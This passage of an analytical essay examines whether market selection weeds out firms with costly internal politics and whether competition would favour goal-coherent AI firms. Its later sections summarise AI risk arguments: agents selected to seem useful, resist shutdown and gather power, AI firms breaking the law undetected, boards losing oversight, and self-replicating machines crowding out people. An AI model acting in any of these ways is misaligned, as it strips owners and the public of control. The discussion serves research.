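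Friedman went further in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), arguing that economists can assume firms act as if they were maximising their expected returns. In his account, a firm prospers when its behaviour happens to match what a well-informed profit maximiser would do, and otherwise it loses resources and needs outside money to survive. By this reasoning, firms with avoidable influence costs should be losing resources, and any internal politics that remains should be too expensive to remove.

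Alchian's version doesn't imply this, because a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. The fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners are loafing. If every firm in an industry loses 5 percent of its output to internal lobbying, none of them will go bankrupt because of it.

Long survival isn't good evidence of efficiency either. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins and each pair plays until its players are level again. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Similarly, a firm that has lasted a century may just be one of the lucky few among many that started.

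### What selection needs

Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in his 1964 dissertation, using simple models of an evolving industry. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned.

He and Richard Nelson took the criticism further in their 1982 book, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe a model from the book in which Friedman's conclusion holds. Prices are fixed, all firms have access to the same technology, and firms grow by reinvesting their profits, so the most profitable type of firm eventually dominates. Three conditions must hold for selection to remove firms with costly internal politics in this way.

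1. Differences between firms last. If the amount of lobbying in a firm changes with every new chief executive, the firm that grows because of this year's profit may be a very political one next year.
2. Growth follows profit. A well-run firm won't displace its rivals if its owners take the extra profit out or don't want a bigger business.
3. A firm passes on its traits as it grows. If a firm with little politics doubles its staff and the newcomers lobby as much as people do elsewhere, it has grown but lost much of its advantage.

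### How long selection takes

Suppose one type of firm has less politics than the rest and grows faster by a constant margin. Its odds of market share are its own share divided by everyone else's, so a share of 1 percent means odds of 1 to 99. If growth compounds continuously, the odds grow exponentially:

**odds after t years = starting odds × e^(margin × t)**

To get from 1 percent of the market to half of it, the odds have to rise 99-fold. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so the time this takes is 4.6 divided by the margin.

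| Growth margin per year | Years to go from 1% to 50% of the market | Market share after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 460 | 1.2% |
| 3 percentage points | 153 | 1.8% |
| 10 percentage points | 46 | 6.9% |
| 30 percentage points | 15 | 80% |

A cost advantage leads to growth only if the firm invests the money it saves. Suppose the firm with $100 million in revenue, which raised its profit from $5 million to $6.9 million by cutting its costs by 2 percent, has $50 million of capital and reinvests all its profit. Its capital grows by 13.8 percent a year, compared with 10 percent for a rival that hasn't cut its costs. With that 3.8-point advantage, firms like it would need about 120 years to grow from 1 percent of the market to half. If both types of firm reinvested only half their profits, it would take about 240 years. Investors who noticed the higher profits could shorten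 these times by putting in more money.

Firms whose advantage fades may never take over the market. Suppose their margin starts at 3 points but shrinks by a tenth each year as new staff arrive and internal politics returns. Added up over all future years, the margins come to only 30 points, which multiplies the odds by 1.35. Firms of this type would never reach 1.4 percent of the market. If the margin started at 30 points and faded at the same rate, their share would level off at about 17 percent.

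### When less efficient firms win

Even lasting differences don't guarantee that the efficient firms win, because their growth can change the prices that made them profitable. Suppose firms with little politics depend on experienced managers who know how to prevent it. As these firms expand, they bid up those managers' pay and may lose their cost advantage while their more political rivals are still in business. In a 2002 model, Blume and Easley showed that similar price changes can let inefficient firms drive out efficient ones.

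Firms that serve their owners best may be more likely to go bankrupt. Dutta and Radner (1999), whose work Blume and Easley summarise, studied a firm that maximises the expected value of the dividends it pays. Such a firm never keeps more than a certain amount of cash, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. A wasteful firm that hoards cash could outlast it.

Luck can have a similar effect. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which good or bad luck carries over from one year to the next and extreme luck is fairly common. Over time, outstanding results in the model come to reflect luck more than skill, and selection can work against the most skilful firms.

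In principle, investors could correct these mistakes by financing only efficient firms. According to Blume and Easley, inefficient firms would never start production if every investor had accurate expectations and could trade in complete markets, where people can insure against any event. If some investors are mistaken, the firms they back can survive as long as those investors have money. Investors probably often misjudge internal politics, since they rarely see how a firm's managers spend their time.

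### How large are the gaps between firms?

*What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2011) reviews studies that compare plants within the same narrow industry. In the average American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th percentile. In China and India the ratio is more than five.

These gaps have many causes, including better equipment, more skilled workers and errors in the data, and nobody knows how much politics adds to them. But they are probably large compared with the output that firms lose to politics. If the plant at the 90th percentile lost a further 10 percent of its output to influence activities, it would still make 1.73 times as much as the one at the 10th. If firms can survive despite gaps this wide, they could easily survive despite influence costs too.

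Individual plants' productivity leads also fade. Syverson reports that 60 to 80 percent of a plant's lead typically remains a year later. If that rate held, a plant 20 percent ahead of its industry now would be only 2 to 7 percent ahead in five years. Measurement errors exaggerate the fading, because a plant whose output is overstated one year will seem to fall back the next. Still, market selection is much weaker when the leaders keep changing.

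*Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2007) scored 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany on 18 practices, such as how they set targets and whether they promote people for good work. Firms with higher scores were more productive and profitable, grew faster and were more likely to survive. Low scores were more common where competition was weak, and in family firms that had passed control to the eldest son.

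One would expect this if competition removes badly run firms, although managers may also try harder when they have strong rivals. But the scores are a poor measure of politics, because a firm gets a lower score for promoting by seniority even if that is its best defence against lobbying.

A field experiment in India shows how badly run firms can survive competition. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom and colleagues, including Milgrom's co-author John Roberts, gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants of large textile firms, and productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year. Many owners hadn't known about the recommended practices or hadn't believed they would be profitable. Better-run rivals had not driven these firms out, apparently because a principal-agent problem kept the rivals from growing: their owners had limited time to manage a larger business and were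 reluctant to let anyone outside the family make decisions.

### Selection on profit

Firms survive by making profits, and an inefficient firm can be profitable if its customers will pay more. Suppose one bakery makes a loaf for $2.00 and sells it for $2.20. Internal quarrels raise a second bakery's cost to $2.30 a loaf, but its better location lets it charge $2.80. The second bakery is less efficient but earns $0.50 on each loaf, compared with $0.20 for the first.

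Most studies can't distinguish these two bakeries, because they measure output by sales value, which makes a high price look like efficiency. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying 11 fairly uniform products, including bread, gasoline and ready-mixed concrete, for which American census records gave both quantities and prices. Plants that made more from the same inputs were more likely to survive, as the selection argument implies, but differences in demand for a plant's product affected survival more. Efficient plants also tended to charge less, so part of their advantage went to their customers.

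Selection also seems to have weakened in the United States. In *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020) found that jobs had been moving between American businesses more slowly since the 1980s because hiring and firing had become less responsive to differences in productivity. Those differences had widened, so the slowdown did not happen because businesses had become more alike. The weaker response held back productivity in the economy as a whole.

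In the worked example, a weaker response means that the same productivity advantage produces a smaller growth margin. If the response halved, a margin of 3 points would fall to 1.5, and the time needed to reach half the market would double to about 306 years. The study suggests that political firms now face less of a threat from better-run rivals than they did in the 1980s, though it doesn't show that politics became more common.

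### How a political firm stays in business

A firm with market power can waste money and still be profitable. If a firm has $100 million in revenue and $80 million in costs before any internal lobbying, it can lose $5 million to lobbying and still make $15 million in profit. The same loss would leave no profit for a firm with the same revenue and $95 million in other costs. Competition therefore puts the least pressure on the firms whose managers have the most profit to fight over.

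Size can also bring benefits that outweigh the politics it causes. Suppose two firms merge and save 6 percent of their costs by buying supplies together, but internal lobbying and bad decisions add back 4 percent. The merged firm still has a 2 percent cost advantage over its smaller rivals, so competition favours the more political firm. Size can also help in a credit crisis, when a conglomerate can move money between its divisions.

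Large firms may have some protection from failure even when they are inefficient. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes work by Barnett (1997), who assumed that large organizations have advantages unrelated to their competitive strength that keep them from failing. Small firms lack these advantages, so they have to be stronger competitors to survive. As this predicts, Barnett found that large survivors put less competitive pressure on other firms. In simulations by Carroll and Harrison (1994), weak types of organization often persisted after gaining an early foothold.

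Above all, a firm's human rivals have costly internal politics too. If the firms in an industry lose between 4 and 6 percent of their output to influence activities, the worst firm produces only about 2 percent less than the best. Only a new kind of firm could avoid the 4 percent that they all lose, and the owners of existing firms may not know that such a firm is possible.

### Why firms evolve poorly

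The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that firms hardly evolve, because they can't copy themselves. Evolution requires variation, selection and replication. Firms vary widely and many go bankrupt, but a spun-off division may be nothing like its parent, and an acquired business keeps its own character. If firms could copy themselves as bacteria do, Gwern would expect the descendants of one superb company to have taken over every industry within 50 years.

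Alchian thought that imitation could play the role of heredity, since managers copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) credit Nelson and Winter with applying the idea of replication to firms. But managers can see a rival's prices and advertising much more easily than the habits that keep the rival's division heads from lobbying. Even managers in the same company often fail to copy each other. In *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (2019), Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed about 35,000 American manufacturing plants and found that 40 percent of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same firm.

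Gwern probably overstates how hard it is for firms to copy their practices. Restaurant chains open thousands of similar branches, so firms can copy a routine that fits in a manual. Judgement and trust among senior managers are harder to write down, and a firm's politics mostly involves these. Gwern's claim that the average firm is little more efficient than one 50 years ago, apart from its technology, is also an impression rather than a measurement.

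This evolution works poorly, but Gwern thinks firms can't do without the test of profit and loss. Inside a firm, managers plan most of what they do without market prices and judge the results by measures such as the number of daily users. These measures give quick feedback, but they can be wrong, and people can lobby over them. A division head might win a bigger budget by showing fast growth in users who will never pay. Headquarters may believe the figures for years, but revenue eventually falls short. The test of profit and loss would matter even in a firm with no politics, because its members might all believe in the same bad plan.

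However, firms learn slowly and imprecisely from other firms' bankruptcies. A large company such as Sears can take decades to fail, and when it does, nobody can easily tell which of its millions of decisions were to blame. Even if the cause was internal politics, the surviving firms may never find out, because it could also have been a bad location, too little research or a change in the law.

Gwern compares this to a 2018 experiment in which DeepMind trained 30 AI agents to play capture the flag, a team game. Each agent learned quickly from the points it scored during a match, but an agent can score points and still lose, so a slower process compared the agents by how often they won and replaced the weaker ones with slightly altered copies of the better ones. In a market, though, nobody can replace a bankrupt firm with a copy of its best rival.

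## Would competition favour goal-coherent AI firms?

Competition could favour AI firms without favouring goal coherence. Most writers who expect AI firms to outcompete human firms point to speed, low cost and copying, which would help an AI firm even if its instances had conflicting goals. Goal coherence raises profit only if it reduces influence costs by more than it increases the costs of computing, checking and shared mistakes. The shops and cafés that AI agents ran in 2026 lost money, mostly for reasons unrelated to internal politics.

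### Copying a firm that works

Human firms evolve poorly because they can't copy themselves. Dwarkesh Patel expects that AI firms will be able to. An AI firm could copy a whole successful team, including the way its members work together, and assign a thousand copies to different projects. Investors who admired Elon Musk's record in hardware could start 100 companies in different industries, each with an AI version of Musk and $100 million. If another manager did better, copies of that manager would run the next set of companies.

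A human firm's advantage can fade as it hires people from elsewhere, but an AI firm that grew by copying its AIs would keep its advantage. It could also grow as fast as it could pay for computers, since it wouldn't have to find and train staff. If AI firms doubled in size every year relative to their human rivals, they would go from 1 percent of a market to half of it in under seven years. If they grew 3 percentage points faster per year, the same change would take more than 150 years.

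Copying makes expensive training worthwhile too. No company would spend $10 million training one employee, but if 10,000 copies share the benefit, the cost is $1,000 per copy.

Goal coherence plays a small part in this. Copying would reproduce a brilliant team whose members fight over credit as faithfully as a harmonious one. An advantage that everyone can copy also doesn't last. Patel notes that General Motors could clone engineers as good as Tesla's and still lack Tesla's driving data. If rivals can all buy the same loyal AI managers, goal coherence may help AI firms beat human firms, but it won't help them beat each other.

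### Selection among the agents themselves

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the theory of evolution to AI agents. Natural selection requires that agents differ, that new ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI agents meet all three conditions and would evolve quickly. An AI that thinks a million times faster than a person does the equivalent of 11 days of human thinking every second. It can also copy itself immediately, while raising and educating a new human worker takes about 20 years.

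None of this requires agents to share a goal, and selection among agents could even destroy goal coherence. Hendrycks expects that some of the agents that spread will only appear useful, will make themselves hard to switch off, or will gather power. Such agents would bring private stakes back into the firm.

Competition between firms works against the spread of self-promoters within them, because firms with more cooperative agents should grow faster. Suppose firm A has 90 team players and 10 self-promoters, and firm B has 50 of each. In both firms, self-promoters are copied 10 percent more than team players. But in a year, the number of team players grows from 90 to 126 in firm A and stays at 50 in firm B.

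| | Team players at the start | Team players a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 90.0% | 89.1% |
| Firm B | 50.0% | 47.6% |
| Both firms together | 70.0% | 71.4% |

The share of cooperative agents rises across the industry even as it falls within each firm. This rise can't last, because firm B will eventually be too small to affect the industry-wide share, while self-promoters will still be spreading in firm A. To prevent that spread, a firm would have to stop using agents' individual results to decide which ones to copy.

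### An economy that needs fewer people

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch (2021) tells a story in which management software spreads through nearly every industry, and companies that don't hand their decisions over to it fall behind. The most automated companies close deals faster and trade more and more with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. People enjoy cheap goods, but even board members can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people are sure the companies' aims are harmful, they depend on the companies too much to stop them.

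Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and with banks that keep up with the automated companies, to argue that competitive pressure leads to the same result whoever takes each step. In one version, countries with looser rules attract these companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. The companies are separate firms that bargain with each other, so each could have plenty of internal politics as long as it was faster and cheaper than its human rivals.

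Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also expect people to lose influence without any plot by AI systems. Firms that insist on close human oversight would decide more slowly and lose business. Investors would prefer firms that can add workers just by buying computing power. Governments also tax and regulate human labour much more than AI, and a firm that avoids payroll taxes by using AI saves the same amount whether or not its agents cooperate.

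About 60 percent of American national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did that work, people would lose most of the money they now use to influence the economy as consumers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume AI keeps improving without interruption.

### When does goal coherence pay for itself?

To find out what goal coherence contributes, we have to set aside the savings from cheap AI labour and count only what changes when all the managers are copies with one goal. Coherence pays if:

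**saving in influence costs > extra computing + extra checking + expected loss from shared errors**

The table compares an AI firm with a human-managed rival, each with $100 million in output. All the figures are assumptions, in millions of dollars a year. The AI firm avoids 80 percent of the rival's influence costs, but it needs extra computing to tell every instance enough about the other divisions to act on the shared goal. A shared error costs $50 million and has a 2 percent chance of happening in any year, or 5 percent in the last column.

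| | Middling case | Rival with little politics | Frequent shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's influence costs | 5.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| AI firm's saving | 4.0 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Extra computing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Extra checking | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Expected loss from shared errors | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Net gain from coherence | +1.0 | −1.4 | −0.5 |

With a 2 percent chance of a shared error, the AI firm breaks even with a rival that loses 3.75 percent of its output to influence activities. Human firms plausibly lose from 1 or 2 percent to about 10 percent, so on these assumptions coherence would give the AI firm an advantage over only some rivals.

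These averages understate the danger of shared errors, because a firm that makes $5 million a year may not survive a $50 million loss. If the chance of such a loss is 2 percent a year, a third of these firms would suffer one within 20 years, and at 5 percent almost two-thirds would.

Shared errors are also hard to notice. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that when every copy makes the same mistake, a human operator sees several agents that have checked the work and agree. Hendrycks notes that varied groups are less likely to fail all at once. But different models may not share a goal as closely as copies do, so the firm might have to accept some internal politics to get better checking.

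Savings on labour could easily outweigh these effects. If the AI firm replaces managers who cost $8 million with $2 million of computing, it gains another $6 million and beats its rival in every column. Markets would then favour AI firms even where goal coherence was a net loss, and such a firm might do even better with managers that had less in common.

### Human firms can use the same agents

A human firm can buy the same AI models and keep its managers. *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which AI tools raised workers' productivity by 14 percent on average, and by 34 percent for novices. AI could also reduce politics in a human firm, because an agent with no stake in the budget could check each division's forecast. Headquarters usually lacks a disinterested source for this.

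If the rival in the middling case halved its influence costs this way, to $2.5 million, the AI firm's saving would fall to $1.5 million, and its coherence would cost $1.5 million more than it saved. The human firm would still have politics, because its managers would have careers to protect and could lobby over which questions the agent asked. But the AI firm has to beat the best mixture of people and AI, not just today's human firms.

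AI might also leave human firms with fewer managers. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) derives conditions under which AI reduces the best number of management layers, so that each remaining manager supervises more people. A firm with 64 workers needs 21 managers on three levels if each supervises four people, but only nine on two levels if each supervises eight. Employees would have fewer promotions to fight over, but more of them would be trying to impress each boss, so politics could increase or decrease.

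*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) presents a model in which automation first makes the hierarchy steeper, because it takes over routine work while the experts stay. When AI becomes capable and reliable enough, the firm hires only workers who know enough to correct it themselves, and the layer of experts above them disappears. This change comes from what workers know and how often AI makes mistakes, so a flatter firm is not necessarily less political.

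### Larger firms or smaller ones?

Patel expects AI firms to become much larger than today's firms. He draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a firm does work itself when that costs less than buying it from others. If copies of one AI communicate almost perfectly, a firm has little reason to pay another company's markup. But Patel doesn't expect one firm to take over the economy, because a firm that grows too large risks losing touch with market demand.

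Hadfield and Koh describe other forces that favour large firms. AI agents produce training data as they work, and a large firm can use the data to improve all its agents at once. Skills that agents learn in one industry may also carry over to others. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, a fall in coordination costs can suddenly turn an economy of many specialist firms into one with a few large firms that operate in many industries. Goal coherence could help lower those costs, but the gains from data don't depend on it.

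Klein and Wieczorek answer that AI also makes it cheaper to deal with other firms. Suppose it costs $10 to organise a task inside a firm and $12 to buy it outside. If AI reduces these costs to $4 inside and $3 outside, the firm will buy the task outside even though running a large firm has become cheaper.

Their argument relies on common technical standards. If 20 suppliers each connect separately to all the others, there are 190 connections to maintain. With a shared standard, each supplier connects once, so there are 20. The main remaining task is checking the work. This takes little effort if the buyer can test each supplier's part separately with reusable tests, but much more if every part has to fit every other, as in a bank's central accounts.

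Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect AI to produce larger firms in fields where knowledge is stable, such as logistics and manufacturing, and smaller ones where it changes quickly, such as law, medicine and software. A specialist in legal research can spread the cost of keeping up with new rules over hundreds of clients, whereas a large firm has to pay to keep up in every field it enters.

Klein and Wieczorek also argue that a buyer can drop a poor outside supplier at once, while politics and career concerns protect a poor team inside a large firm. A goal-coherent AI firm would avoid this disadvantage because it would close a weak team as readily as a buyer drops a supplier, but it would still have to stay competitive in every field. Klein and Wieczorek haven't tested their model on data from real firms, and they founded a company that builds technology for this kind of business.

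Small firms may also avoid internal politics without goal coherence. *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (International Business Times, 2026) describes entrepreneurs who use teams of AI agents instead of employees. An owner who works alone has no division heads to placate. If many industries moved to such firms, influence costs inside firms could fall substantially, though some lobbying would shift to suppliers competing for the owner's attention.

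### Who signs the contract?

A firm has to own property, make contracts and answer for harm. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents have no equivalent of the registration systems that let courts identify people and companies. Lawmakers could make a registered person answer for everything an agent does, but few legal systems hold people liable for acts they couldn't foresee or prevent. Lawmakers could instead treat agents like corporations, with assets a court could seize.

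Until the law changes, an AI firm needs human owners and usually human directors, and these people have their own private stakes. This might not slow AI firms down much. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of automated companies, most countries still require human directors, who let AI do much or all of their work. Regulators in the story also break up large conglomerates, partly because splitting up an automated company usually wastes less than splitting up a human one. If real regulators did the same, large AI firms might not keep the markets they won.

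### Could AI make human firms more political?

A division head who once spent three weeks on a persuasive study can now have an AI model write one in an afternoon. In Powell's model, making this kind of lobbying easier increases waste. Suppose AI halves the cost of tilting the evidence, so that an effort of e costs ¼e² instead of ½e². In the earlier example with divided control, each manager then raises their effort from 1 to 2, and the total influence cost rises from 1 to 2.

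In the model, managers correct perfectly for the extra slant and still trust the study. A real headquarters that receives many polished studies might trust all of them less, which would discourage lobbying but also waste the good information in them. It could also use AI to look for weak claims. Nobody has reliably measured whether AI has increased lobbying inside firms. If it has, human firms will find it harder to compete with goal-coherent ones.

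### What AI-run businesses have earned

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, opened a San Francisco shop managed by an agent named Luna. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reported that Luna handled hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greeted customers and filled the shelves. One of the company's founders said in *when an ai agent opens a new store* that Luna could do each task but might lack "a strategic element"; the shop had taken in only $2,000 by then. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a September report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

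Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an AI agent named Mona. According to an account quoted by Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs in the first week, although the café had no stove. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days. On many of those days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

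These businesses show that computing alone can cost more than a small firm earns, but they don't test goal coherence, because a single agent manages each one and no divisions compete for a budget. Their problems look like poor judgement and memory. Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the policy it wrote, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Better models might avoid such mistakes, so losses in 2026 don't rule out profits later.

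Lobbying by outsiders can also be expensive. According to Slashdot, Anthropic's AI-run vending machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked it into giving away its whole stock.

Some human-run firms built around AI have done much better. Klein and Wieczorek cite an estimate that Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, had $200 million in revenue with fewer than 40 employees, or more than $5 million per employee. But in 2014, before today's AI agents existed, WhatsApp served 450 million users with about 55 employees. Software companies can often serve many customers with few staff, and a firm of 40 people may have little politics because it is small. No study has isolated reduced politics as the cause of an AI-heavy firm's success, and the evidence that such firms need fewer management layers is mostly theoretical.

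### Efficient at what?

Even if markets reward goal coherence, they may not reward goals that serve owners or the public. Suppose two AI firms are equally coherent, but one tells its agents never to break the law and the other tells them not to get caught. Hendrycks expects some companies to use the second instruction. If the second firm saves $2 million a year by breaking the law and pays an average of $500,000 a year in fines, it has $1.5 million more to invest and can grow faster. An employee of a human firm might refuse to take part or report the crime, but agents that all shared the firm's aim would have no reason to do either.

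Owners care about how a firm makes its money and need to be able to change its course, even when it competes as hard as possible and pays them profits they can spend as they like. A board might find that weekly meetings with its AI chief executive slow the company down, and end them because rival boards have done so. The AI would then make more and more choices that the board would have rejected, even if it followed every instruction, and all the firm's AI instances might agree with those choices.

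Hadfield and Koh describe a more extreme possibility, from a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some machines tend to make too many copies of themselves, and buyers can't reliably tell them from the rest. These machines spread until the whole economy consists of machines making machines, and people consume nothing.
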